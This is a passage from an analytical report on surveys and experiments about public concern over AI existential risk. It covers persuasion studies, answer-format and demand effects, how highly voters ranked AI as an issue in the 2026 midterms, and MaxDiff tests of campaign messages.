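| Hoes and Gilardi | Attention to existential risks, present harms or benefits | Beliefs about what AI could cause, how likely it is and how much it would matter | Straight after reading |
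| Battiston and colleagues | Beliefs about AI's economic effects | Policy support and willingness to sign a petition | Straight after reading, then about two months later |

None of these researchers tested whether people could explain afterwards how AI might cause a catastrophe. Grace and Young asked people to rate their own understanding ("Do you understand this argument?"). Battiston and colleagues required people to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, but the statement was about jobs and the economy.

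### How far an argument moves people

Grace and Young asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then showed each respondent one of eleven texts and repeated the question. In the main round, with about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points. The typical argument therefore had little effect relative to the estimates in the poll, which averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

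The arguments may have had no effect. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

The book talk produced larger changes. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after. Twenty-nine raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

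The most striking result concerns newcomers, the 15 people who said they had previously heard "a little" about the arguments. Nine of them (60%) raised their estimate and none lowered it. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1, which is based on only those nine people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, all nine would have moved up once in 2⁹, or 512, times. It is therefore very unlikely that they moved at random, but the ratio does not show why they moved. Even for a random sample of 15, the 95% interval around 60% would run from about 36% to 80%.

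The average among the 15 newcomers rose by 12 points, or 180 points in total. Respondents chose from seven ranges, mostly 20 points apart in the middle of the scale, so the total is about equal to nine people each moving up one range. The newcomers mostly seem to have moved up one range rather than changed from sceptics into believers.

Few attendees were sceptical to begin with. Before the talk, the median attendee put the risk at 40% to 60% if companies were left largely unimpeded, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Newcomers, who had read little about AI risk, gave estimates before the talk that were similar to everyone else's. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a title about everyone dying, so they may have been readier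 to believe its argument than other people who know as little.

Kestin and Soares asked about previous familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide they had known little before, while someone who had heard nothing new might rate their previous knowledge higher. This alone could make people with little familiarity appear to change their minds more. Asking before the talk would have avoided the problem.

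The ten self-described experts in the audience reacted differently. None raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show a trend. Arguments also failed to persuade people who already had views in a much longer exchange, a four-month tournament between specialists and superforecasters described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The specialists were more pessimistic about AI, and neither side materially changed the other's mind, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. If arguments work mainly on people who haven't heard them before, a campaign is likely to have its largest effect early and gain much less from repetition.

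### When people also see the other side

In Grace and Young's first round, with 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate after reading an argument for AI risk, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. The main round had the opposite result. Grace now attributes the decreases in the first round to the counterarguments printed under each text. When she and Young removed them in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

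The texts came from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. One of them reasons that humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities, so AI with even better abilities would dominate humans. One objection listed below it is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. The objection is one sentence long and comes after the argument, which takes several steps to follow.

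Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, and 40 people is a small sample. Still, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. A reader of the post suggested following each objection with a reply. The Harvard event came close to this, since Soares could answer Kestin's objections, and estimates there rose. The audiences were so different that this comparison only hints that replies matter, but the idea would be easy to test by showing randomly assigned groups the argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply.

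The result should worry anyone who hopes that a short explanation will create lasting concern, because people outside a survey sooner or later hear the objections too. An increase in concern that disappears after an objection about beetles is a weak basis for a political movement, though a good reply might restore the concern just as easily.

Texts about familiar human problems getting worse seemed to raise estimates most: AI might let some people impose a future that others would find catastrophic, speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, or make events move too fast for people to control. Texts that presented AI as a rival with its own goals did less well. But with eleven texts and about 500 people, each text had only about 45 readers, so much of the ranking could be chance.

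The argument from expert opinion performed worst, which surprised Grace because people use it so often in public. Readers learned from the text that experts frequently put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at around 5%. The poll's median estimate was 11%, so most readers probably started above the experts' figure. Lowering an estimate after learning that experts give a lower one is sensible, and is perhaps the clearest sign in the poll that people understood what they read. The same text might alarm people who started at 1%.

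### How the answer format changes the estimate

Grace and Young collected probabilities in three formats: a text box, a slider and buttons showing ranges. Before reading any argument, people who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Two of the buttons were "<1%" and "1–5%", and Young suggests that seeing them made such low answers more acceptable. A similar effect may explain the median of 1% that Public First found in 2023, when it offered six options.

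The slider made people change their answers more often, both up and down. Grace points out that it's hard to hit the same number twice on a slider if you don't remember it. Someone who answers 31% and later 34% may not have changed their mind. Such slips largely cancel out in an average, but they inflate both the share of people who appear to have been persuaded and the share who appear to have been put off.

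The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the four-month tournament between June and October 2022, found a far larger effect in an accompanying survey of the public. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then gave their answer in the form "1-in-X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

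In the follow-up, respondents gave odds instead of percentages and also saw how rare some familiar events are. Either change could have lowered their answers. To tell which did, the institute would have had to show another group the same examples as percentages. In either case, many people seem to hold a belief like "possible but very unlikely" and to express it with whatever numbers seem natural for the question's format. On a percentage scale, 2% seems very low, even though it is about 6,000 times the chance of being killed by lightning.

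A change between two answers in the same format is safer to interpret than either answer alone, but the format can hide changes too. The lowest option at the Harvard talk was "under 5%", so an attendee who went from one in a million to 4% would have given the same answer both times. The number of points on a rating scale can also affect the result. In one of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 and by 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase was about 6% of the shorter scale's range and 3% of the longer one's, and only the increase on the shorter scale remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

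### Answering to please the researcher

People who take part in a study often guess what it is about and give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who rates the risk at 30%, reads an argument that AI is dangerous and then sees the same question again can easily guess that their number is supposed to go up. They may answer 40% out of politeness or because repeating the first answer would make them look inattentive. The researcher can't distinguish this rise from one caused by learning.

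The Harvard survey was especially open to this. Attendees answered the same questions on the same evening before and after a speaker argued that AI would kill everyone. Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper on the survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. They also note that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and interpret this as evidence that their beliefs really changed. But someone who wants to appear persuaded can report both a higher estimate and more confidence in it.

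The lack of a control group matters for the same reason. A control group would answer the questions twice and feel the same expectations, but hear no real argument. If its answers changed only from a wish to please, while the first group's changed from both learning and a wish to please, subtracting the control group's change from the first group's would leave the effect of learning. Outside events aren't the problem, because hardly anything else could have changed people's views of AI within an hour.

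Grace and Young included something close to this. They introduced one of their eleven texts with the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it only explained that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers trying to please the researchers would have raised their estimates after this text too. Eight of the ten real arguments raised estimates more than it did, and two did worse. This suggests that content made some difference, but the evidence is weak because each text had only about 45 readers.

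The music text also ranked third when respondents rated how compelling the arguments were. Grace considers this evidence against the idea that the public can recognize a good argument. Some respondents may have rated it highly because they agreed, reasonably, that AI will be important in music. Other responses are harder to explain. One person gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Ratings of how convincing a message is are evidently a poor substitute for measuring whether it has any effect.

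### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics have argued that focusing on extinction diverts attention from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Respondents saw five headlines with opening sentences about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

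Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on the five-point scale. These changes are small, and Hoes and Gilardi suspected that their question mixed up how likely a harm is with how much it would matter. From May they also asked about these separately, with likelihood measured over the next ten years, but the article's main text doesn't report whether the headlines changed either rating for existential risk. The original question is also ambiguous because they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can think AI is capable of causing extinction without expecting it to happen.

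The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In May, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did, which was just short of significance after correction. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance if all were false. In June, in the largest of the three experiments, the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points. The reported *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which makes a fall as large as the one in May implausible, at least for Americans.

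The existential headlines, if anything, also raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in February and a weaker 0.12 in June. Perhaps any alarming news about AI makes people more suspicious of it. The control group read nothing, so comparisons with it can't separate the effect of the headlines' subject from the effect of being reminded that AI is in the news.

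Respondents could also rate everything highly, whereas governments have limited staff and newspapers have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that individual readers don't stop caring about bias after reading about extinction. But the study didn't test whether politicians or editors drop one subject for the other, which is a large part of what the critics fear.

In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. People who had fully taken in what extinction means would surely have rated it as far worse than misinformation or lost jobs. The ten-point scale may partly explain the equal ratings, since anyone who gave misinformation a ten could not rate extinction higher. But it is also possible that many people who worry about "existential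 risk" picture something less than everyone's death.

### From opinions to petitions

Battiston and colleagues first tested what people knew about automation and AI, and paid them half a euro or half a dollar if their answer to one randomly chosen question was right. Only 12% guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high. When asked how systems like ChatGPT work, 24% correctly chose prediction techniques, and the rest chose a fixed set of rules or an intelligence that replicates the human brain. Random guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time, so many respondents must have had a mistaken belief rather than no idea.

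The experiment didn't correct these mistakes. About 70% of respondents read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, and the rest read nothing. The optimistic politician promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to support AI and to protect workers. The experiment therefore shows how people react to political messages about AI, not whether knowing more facts changes their views. People's prior knowledge of AI made no significant difference to how they reacted.

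The statements changed what people wanted politicians to do. Among people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with this group.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
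| Mention job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to offer a signature for it. A campaign that tests its messages only by asking about policy support could therefore choose one that discourages people from acting. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention most, but it did not significantly increase willingness to sign anything.

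The fall came from people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effect on jobs. They may have wanted action but decided it was too early to sign for a particular solution because the forecast was uncertain. They may also dislike politicians. Nobody in the experiment read the same text from a scientist or a journalist, so it's unclear whether the content or the speaker put them off.

Respondents' wish to please the researcher can explain some of these results better than others. People who have just read about job losses and answered a quiz on the text will naturally mention job losses when asked for their reasons, so the 12.1-point rise may reflect little more than memory of the text. Support for redistribution rose after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so this rise doesn't look like agreement with a particular argument. The paper's discussion section, however, states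 that the statements did not increase demand for redistribution, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's results. The drop in willingness to sign a petition is probably a real effect, because respondents eager to please would be unlikely to become less willing to sign.

Signing a petition takes little effort, but more than saying that one would sign. Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, and about 3% did. The polling company allowed the petition link only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so they could establish the statements' effect only on intentions to sign.

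### Whether the effects last

Of the four studies, only Battiston and colleagues' reports a follow-up survey of the same people. In December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the first survey, 2,991 of the 11,418 respondents answered a second one. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred.

With about 750 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 5 points. The second survey would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's effect if it had remained at 6.7 points, but could have missed it if it had shrunk by half. Donald Trump also won the American presidency and the German government collapsed between the two surveys, and either event could have outweighed the effect of a fictional politician's views on robots.

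Battiston and colleagues see their result as typical of priming, which brings a subject to mind for a while, and they cite earlier research in which the effects of new information lasted longer. An argument that someone has understood might therefore have a longer effect than a political statement, since people can go through it again when they next read about AI. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. In the second survey, half of the respondents said that they had become politically active on AI or automation or would do so, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. Such conversations could prolong an effect, or they could introduce people to the counterarguments.

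Asking again after a month would also help detect demand effects. A newcomer who raised their estimate in a Harvard lecture hall, minutes after hearing the speaker, may have been convinced or just polite. Politeness would be a much less likely explanation if the same person still gave the higher number several weeks later, at home, to a pollster who didn't mention the talk.

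## Believing in the danger and ranking it as a political issue

People who believe that AI could cause human extinction may still care more about rent or healthcare when they vote. Issue priority, which political scientists call salience, is where a person ranks AI among other public problems. When the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered US voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction.

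### Believers who don't rank AI

The 25% in the title of Jain's article on the poll is the share of voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. *The Argument* reserves its full cross-tabulations for paying subscribers, but the overlap formula shows that the figure is possible. In total, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and at most 6% could have both thought so and ranked AI, so between 21% and 27% thought extinction likely without ranking AI. Misreading the 25% as the share of all voters who thought extinction likely would lower the minimum to 19%, which is too low.

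With the 25%, the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| Share of voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Don't think so | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the believers ranked AI among their top two issues (2 of 27 percentage points), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73). If the two answers were unrelated, about 1.6% of respondents (27% × 6%) would have given both, which also rounds to 2%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true overlap could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, so as many as 11% of the believers may have ranked AI that highly.

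Thinking that AI will probably wipe out humanity therefore made little or no difference to whether voters treated AI as a priority. Many who did prioritise it didn't expect extinction, and presumably had jobs, data centres or something else in mind. A few may have prioritised it because they want more AI.

The title's claim that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Voters could list only two issues, so someone who would have put AI third counts the same as someone who never thinks about it. The article also says in some places that these voters think extinction is "likely" and in others that they think it "could" happen. If some respondents meant only that it could happen, it is less surprising that they ranked other problems higher.

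### Three ways to measure priority

Polls from 2026 put the share of Americans who consider AI important anywhere from 1% to 66%, depending mostly on the type of question.

Open-ended questions are the most demanding type. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no row for AI, and the closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", stayed at 1% or less every month from April to October 2026. In October, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living.

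Gallup sorts these answers into categories, so someone who says "jobs" because a chatbot has replaced them may be counted under unemployment. Gallup also asks about "today," so someone who expects dangerous AI in ten years could honestly leave it out, however frightened they are.

In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. The question was open-ended and did not use the word "today". The economy came first with 29%, including 15% who mentioned the cost of living. Pew listed every answer given by at least 4% of respondents, and AI was not among them.

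Pollsters can also offer a list of issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose the "biggest issue facing the country today" from 16 options in random order, then the second biggest from the remaining 15. People may see problems on a list that they might otherwise have forgotten, but they can still choose only one or two. If everyone picks one of 16 issues, the average issue gets about 6%, or about 12% if everyone picks two. *The Argument*'s 6% for AI would have been lower if voters had named only one issue.

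When people rate each issue separately, they can call all of them important. In a March poll by Fox News (2026), 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI. Pew's July survey, which also included the open question, found that 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

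| Question in 2026 | Share for AI |
|---|---|
| Most important problem, open (Gallup, April to October) | 1% or less, for all technology |
| One issue for candidates to discuss, open (Pew, July) | Under 4% |
| Two top issues (*The Argument*, May and June) | 6% |
| AI's role in the economy, rated alone: "very" concerned (Pew, July) | 49% |
| AI, rated alone: "extremely" or "very" concerned (Fox News, March) | 66% |

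These results are compatible. If every voter were very worried about AI but slightly more worried about prices and healthcare, 100% would express serious concern and nobody would put AI in their top two. Similarly, in a single survey of voters in spring 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, yet nearly four in five respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI-related job losses, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*.

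Separate ratings of each issue are more informative when pollsters compare them. In the Fox News poll, nine worries scored higher than AI, led by inflation with 86%, and AI tied with the prospect of Iran getting a nuclear weapon. In Pew's survey, AI's role in the economy ranked slightly above people being unable to find work (44% very concerned) and slightly below the price of electricity (54%). By this measure AI is a middling concern. When a question allows only one or two answers, pollsters can't distinguish a middling concern from no concern at all.

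### How much AI worries people day to day

In the second wave of its Pulse survey, conducted between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked roughly 5,600 US adults how much they worried about AI's possible impact on their lives and on society. Of these, 19% answered "not at all", 37% "only a little bit" and 29% "a fair amount", so at most 44% worried a fair amount or more.

About half of the sample, 2,818 people, also rated statements about AI from −3 (disagreement) to +3 (agreement). The statement that AI poses significant danger scored 1.2 on average. A statement about ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy scored 1.4, and one in favour of speeding up AI development scored −0.3.

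So adults on average agreed that AI is dangerous, but most worried about it little or not at all. People can believe something is dangerous and seldom think about it, as smokers may do with cigarettes. Pulse's worry question also covered every effect of AI, from job losses to catastrophe, so the share who regularly worry about extinction must be smaller than the share who worry about AI.

People who worried more tended to agree more strongly that AI poses significant danger, although belief in the danger was much more common than worry. Rethink Priorities also found that people who agreed with one warning about AI tended to agree with the others, including a statement that favoured ethics over more speculative harms. It suspects that these answers reflect a general concern about AI. If so, many people who agree that AI is dangerous won't have a particular danger in mind to rank against inflation.

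### AI in the 2026 midterms

Polls on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 appear to disagree about whether AI affected votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites a finding from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, with 1%. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes an exit poll in which AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

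The type of question also explains much of this difference, because an issue can matter to half of the electorate and still decide very few votes. When voters could name several major factors, nearly nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, according to exit polls cited in The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026). When they had to pick a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, as CBS News (2026) reported on election night.

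The two polls also asked about different things. Data centres are large buildings that use a lot of electricity and water, and people can object to living near one whatever they think of AI. In August, the survey researchers behind Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) found that 65% of 1,000 adults opposed having one built in their community. They asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

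| Reason for opposing data centres | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the 13% concerns AI itself, and in the example the researchers give from that group, the respondent wants better regulation and proof of safety but doesn't mention extinction. Few people mentioned utility bills unprompted, but Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 77% said they worried about higher electricity rates. Prompting probably explains much of that gap, as well as the gap between naming AI and agreeing that it is dangerous.

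Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is wary of such restrictions, but it is right that most of the victories were in Ohio.

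Opposition to data centres is partly linked to opinions about AI. In the CBS News exit poll, a majority of voters thought AI did more harm than good, and these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. But campaigners against extinction risk can't count these voters as supporters, because many would presumably be satisfied if companies built the data centres elsewhere and paid for their own electricity.

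Candidates also gave voters little chance to vote on catastrophic risk. A *Washington Post* analysis of campaign websites, cited in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, found that candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI. Data centres made up by far the largest share of the AI policies they discussed.

Cygnal's poll contains some evidence that voters can rank AI low and still care about it. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Hardly any of them said that AI had decided their vote, yet many evidently wanted politicians to act against these companies. Mills gives no percentages for this question, and naming an industry shows only policy support. Still, politicians could be badly mistaken if they took the 1% to mean that voters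 would ignore the issue.

### Why believers might rank other issues higher

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with *The Argument*'s editor, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until AI affects their own lives. *The Argument* supports this by pointing out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits the explanation but concerns jobs rather than extinction. Also, few voters are software engineers, so most who favour protecting programmers can't be reacting to what AI has done to their own work.

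People may rank AI low because a distant danger feels theoretical to them. That can't explain everyone's low ranking, since half of American adults in the Future of Life Institute's poll expected superhuman AI within five years. No pollster here tested the explanation by asking people who think extinction is likely when they expect it, then checking whether those who gave earlier dates ranked AI higher. Menon and Zhang varied the date in their experiment, but they measured worry and support for policies, not how highly people ranked AI as an issue.

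More evidence supports the explanation that other problems seem more urgent. People who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement most often objected that other problems mattered more, and voters in 2026 named the economy about three times as often as any other subject when asked what candidates should discuss. Current events can also quickly raise concern about a problem. Daniller and colleagues found that 34% of adults were very concerned about petrol prices in January and 56% in July, after American military action against Iran. But competing problems have not kept AI from gaining importance. It gained more over the previous year than any of the other 38 issues in the survey that Gizmodo describes.

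Competition is also an incomplete explanation for the 25%. Someone fully convinced that AI would probably kill everyone they know would be unlikely to rank it below the price of petrol. People who do rank it lower must also think the danger is far away, doubt that anyone can prevent it, or hold the belief less firmly than "likely" suggests. Some of the 27% may have formed their opinion on the spot when answering a closed question, and such a new opinion is unlikely to affect their political priorities.

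Voters may also see no difference between the parties on AI. Several pollsters have checked this in 2026:

- In March, 20% of voters in an NBC News poll thought Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% Democrats. Another 33% said neither was good and 24% that they were about the same, according to The Greek Courier (2026).
- In April, Fox News (2026) found 51% for Democrats and 46% for Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.
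- In July, 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.
- In September, Republicans had a small edge in a *New York Times*/Siena poll, as reported by Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

The Fox News result looks different mainly because nearly everyone chose a party. When NBC's respondents had other options, 57% did not see either party as better. An issue can still matter to voters when the parties are nearly tied on it. In Pew's survey, 37% of adults agreed with Democrats on economic policy and 36% with Republicans, and the economy was still what voters most wanted to hear about. But nearly three-quarters of adults sided with a party on the economy, while only about half can have done so on AI.

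Many voters see neither party as better on AI, but nobody has shown that this is why they rank the issue low. It could explain why AI decides few votes. It explains Gallup's result less well, because someone who thinks both parties handle AI badly can still call it the country's most important problem, just as many people name the government itself.

Party loyalty still strongly influenced votes when candidates disagreed about data centres. Among opponents of data centres in the August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and voting intention remained after the researchers adjusted for partisanship, ideology and demographics, though some people may have adopted the position of a candidate they already favoured. According to CBS News, most Republicans also opposed having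 a data centre in their area but voted mostly for Republicans.

People might also leave AI off their list because they think their vote can't affect it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a webinar reported by Mills that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". This is one adviser's impression, and none of these polls measured it. In Pew's survey, 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans said it really mattered which party won control of Congress, so most registered voters don't consider elections pointless. They may still doubt that Congress can do anything about extinction from AI. A poll could easily ask them this directly, and the answers would be more useful to campaigners than another measure of concern.

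Politicians may also keep the issue low in voters' rankings by saying little about it. In the experiment with a fictitious politician, none of the statements about AI made people significantly more willing to sign a petition. A candidate who expects that response has little reason to talk about AI, and voters who hear less about it have less reason to rank it highly.

These explanations can all be true of different people, and their relative importance could change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022. Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority in the same way. Even a crisis might not make voters think about extinction. After a wave of layoffs, for example, they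 would probably want protection for their jobs.

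## What people say would make them act, and what they do

Most voters rank AI well below the cost of living, so campaigners look for an AI danger that would still get people to act. In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages about six AI dangers on 1,063 people in the United States. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, concludes that extinction is the wrong theme for mobilising the public.

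Trippenbach and one co-author work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses the media to make people care about AI and act on it. The other two work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper treats extinction from AI as a serious danger, so the four had no obvious reason to want that subject to fail. But the Seismic Foundation had already announced in July that people care about AI because of its effects on their families, jobs and mental health, and the test's results support a campaign built on that idea.

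### How MaxDiff scores a message

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Its advantage over separate ratings is that respondents can't rate every message highly.

Each respondent saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so each of the 18 appeared about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is:

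score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

Suppose a message appeared 3,500 times, and respondents picked it as best 600 times and as worst 1,125 times. Its score is (600 − 1,125)/3,500, or −0.15. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to 1, for a message always picked as best. If everyone answered at random, every message would score about zero, so careless respondents shrink the differences between messages but shouldn't change their order. They are less of a problem here than in a poll that reports small percentages.

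Trippenbach and colleagues describe the results by theme:

| Theme | Result | Most receptive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | Ages 25 to 34 |
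| Mental health | More often picked as worst, mainly because of one message | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the result for the youngest adults contradicts this. The theme came last or second to last for most other groups.

### What a low score means

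MaxDiff scores only measure how messages compare with each other. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores average about zero, and some messages must score below zero however good they all are. Suppose everybody would sign a petition after reading any of the messages, but finds the same message about extinction slightly weaker than the rest. They would pick it as worst every time it appeared, and it would score −1. People who would never sign anything could produce the same scores. The researchers could have told these two groups apart by asking, after each question, whether any of the four messages would make the respondent do something.

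The paper is unclear about what respondents were asked to choose. It introduces the test as a way to find the messages that would make people "most likely to take action", such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, but its account of the method has respondents choose the message they find "most compelling". If they chose the most compelling message, the test didn't measure willingness to act, because people can find a warning compelling and do nothing about it. If they chose the message most likely to make them act, the test measured their intentions, but only by comparing one message with another. In either case, respondents took no such action as part of the test.

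In the paper's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political issue, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore score highest in the test but lead people to retrain instead of writing to Congress.

An average score can also hide a committed minority. Suppose 10% of people pick a message as best whenever they see it, while the other 90% never do and pick it as worst 40% of the time. Its score is 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.40, or −0.26, which would put it near the bottom. Yet 10% of American adults is more than 25 million people, and a protest movement can start with far fewer. Trippenbach and colleagues write in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, and suggest that these people are unusual. They may be, but 27% of voters in *The Argument*'s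 poll thought extinction from AI likely, and it would be useful to know how people with that view scored the messages.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Suppose the three messages about existential risk scored 0, −0.15 and −0.30. With a random sample of respondents this size, the margin of error for each score would be about 0.04 at most. But if the three messages were a random draw from all possible messages about extinction, the 95% interval for the theme's true average would run from −0.52 to 0.22. The test can show that these three messages did worse than others, but it is much weaker evidence about how messages on extinction do in general.

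Wording could make a difference. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* recommends vivid stories, based on an experiment in which members of the public read short texts edited to match in length and tone. But in the MaxDiff test, emotional storytelling did worse than plain statements of the risks to jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues say they could compare only a few messages, and they call for more testing.

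The researchers explain the ranking by saying that people respond to concrete, immediate harms and not to abstract or distant ones. The order of the themes only partly fits this explanation. Weapons of mass destruction ranked above mental health and inequality, although far more people have experienced anxiety or low pay than a chemical attack. Respondents may have ranked the themes by how believable they found each danger, or by what was in the news. The researchers also admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that avoiding thoughts of death, or the other psychological barriers they describe, affects how people react to AI risk.

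### The case for talking about extinction anyway

The paper's other main argument is that warnings about extinction have had plenty of publicity since ChatGPT appeared, but no mass movement has followed. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare, while stories about suicides linked to chatbots coincided with a rise in searches for "AI regulation" in August 2025. The researchers call the search data illustrative but limited.

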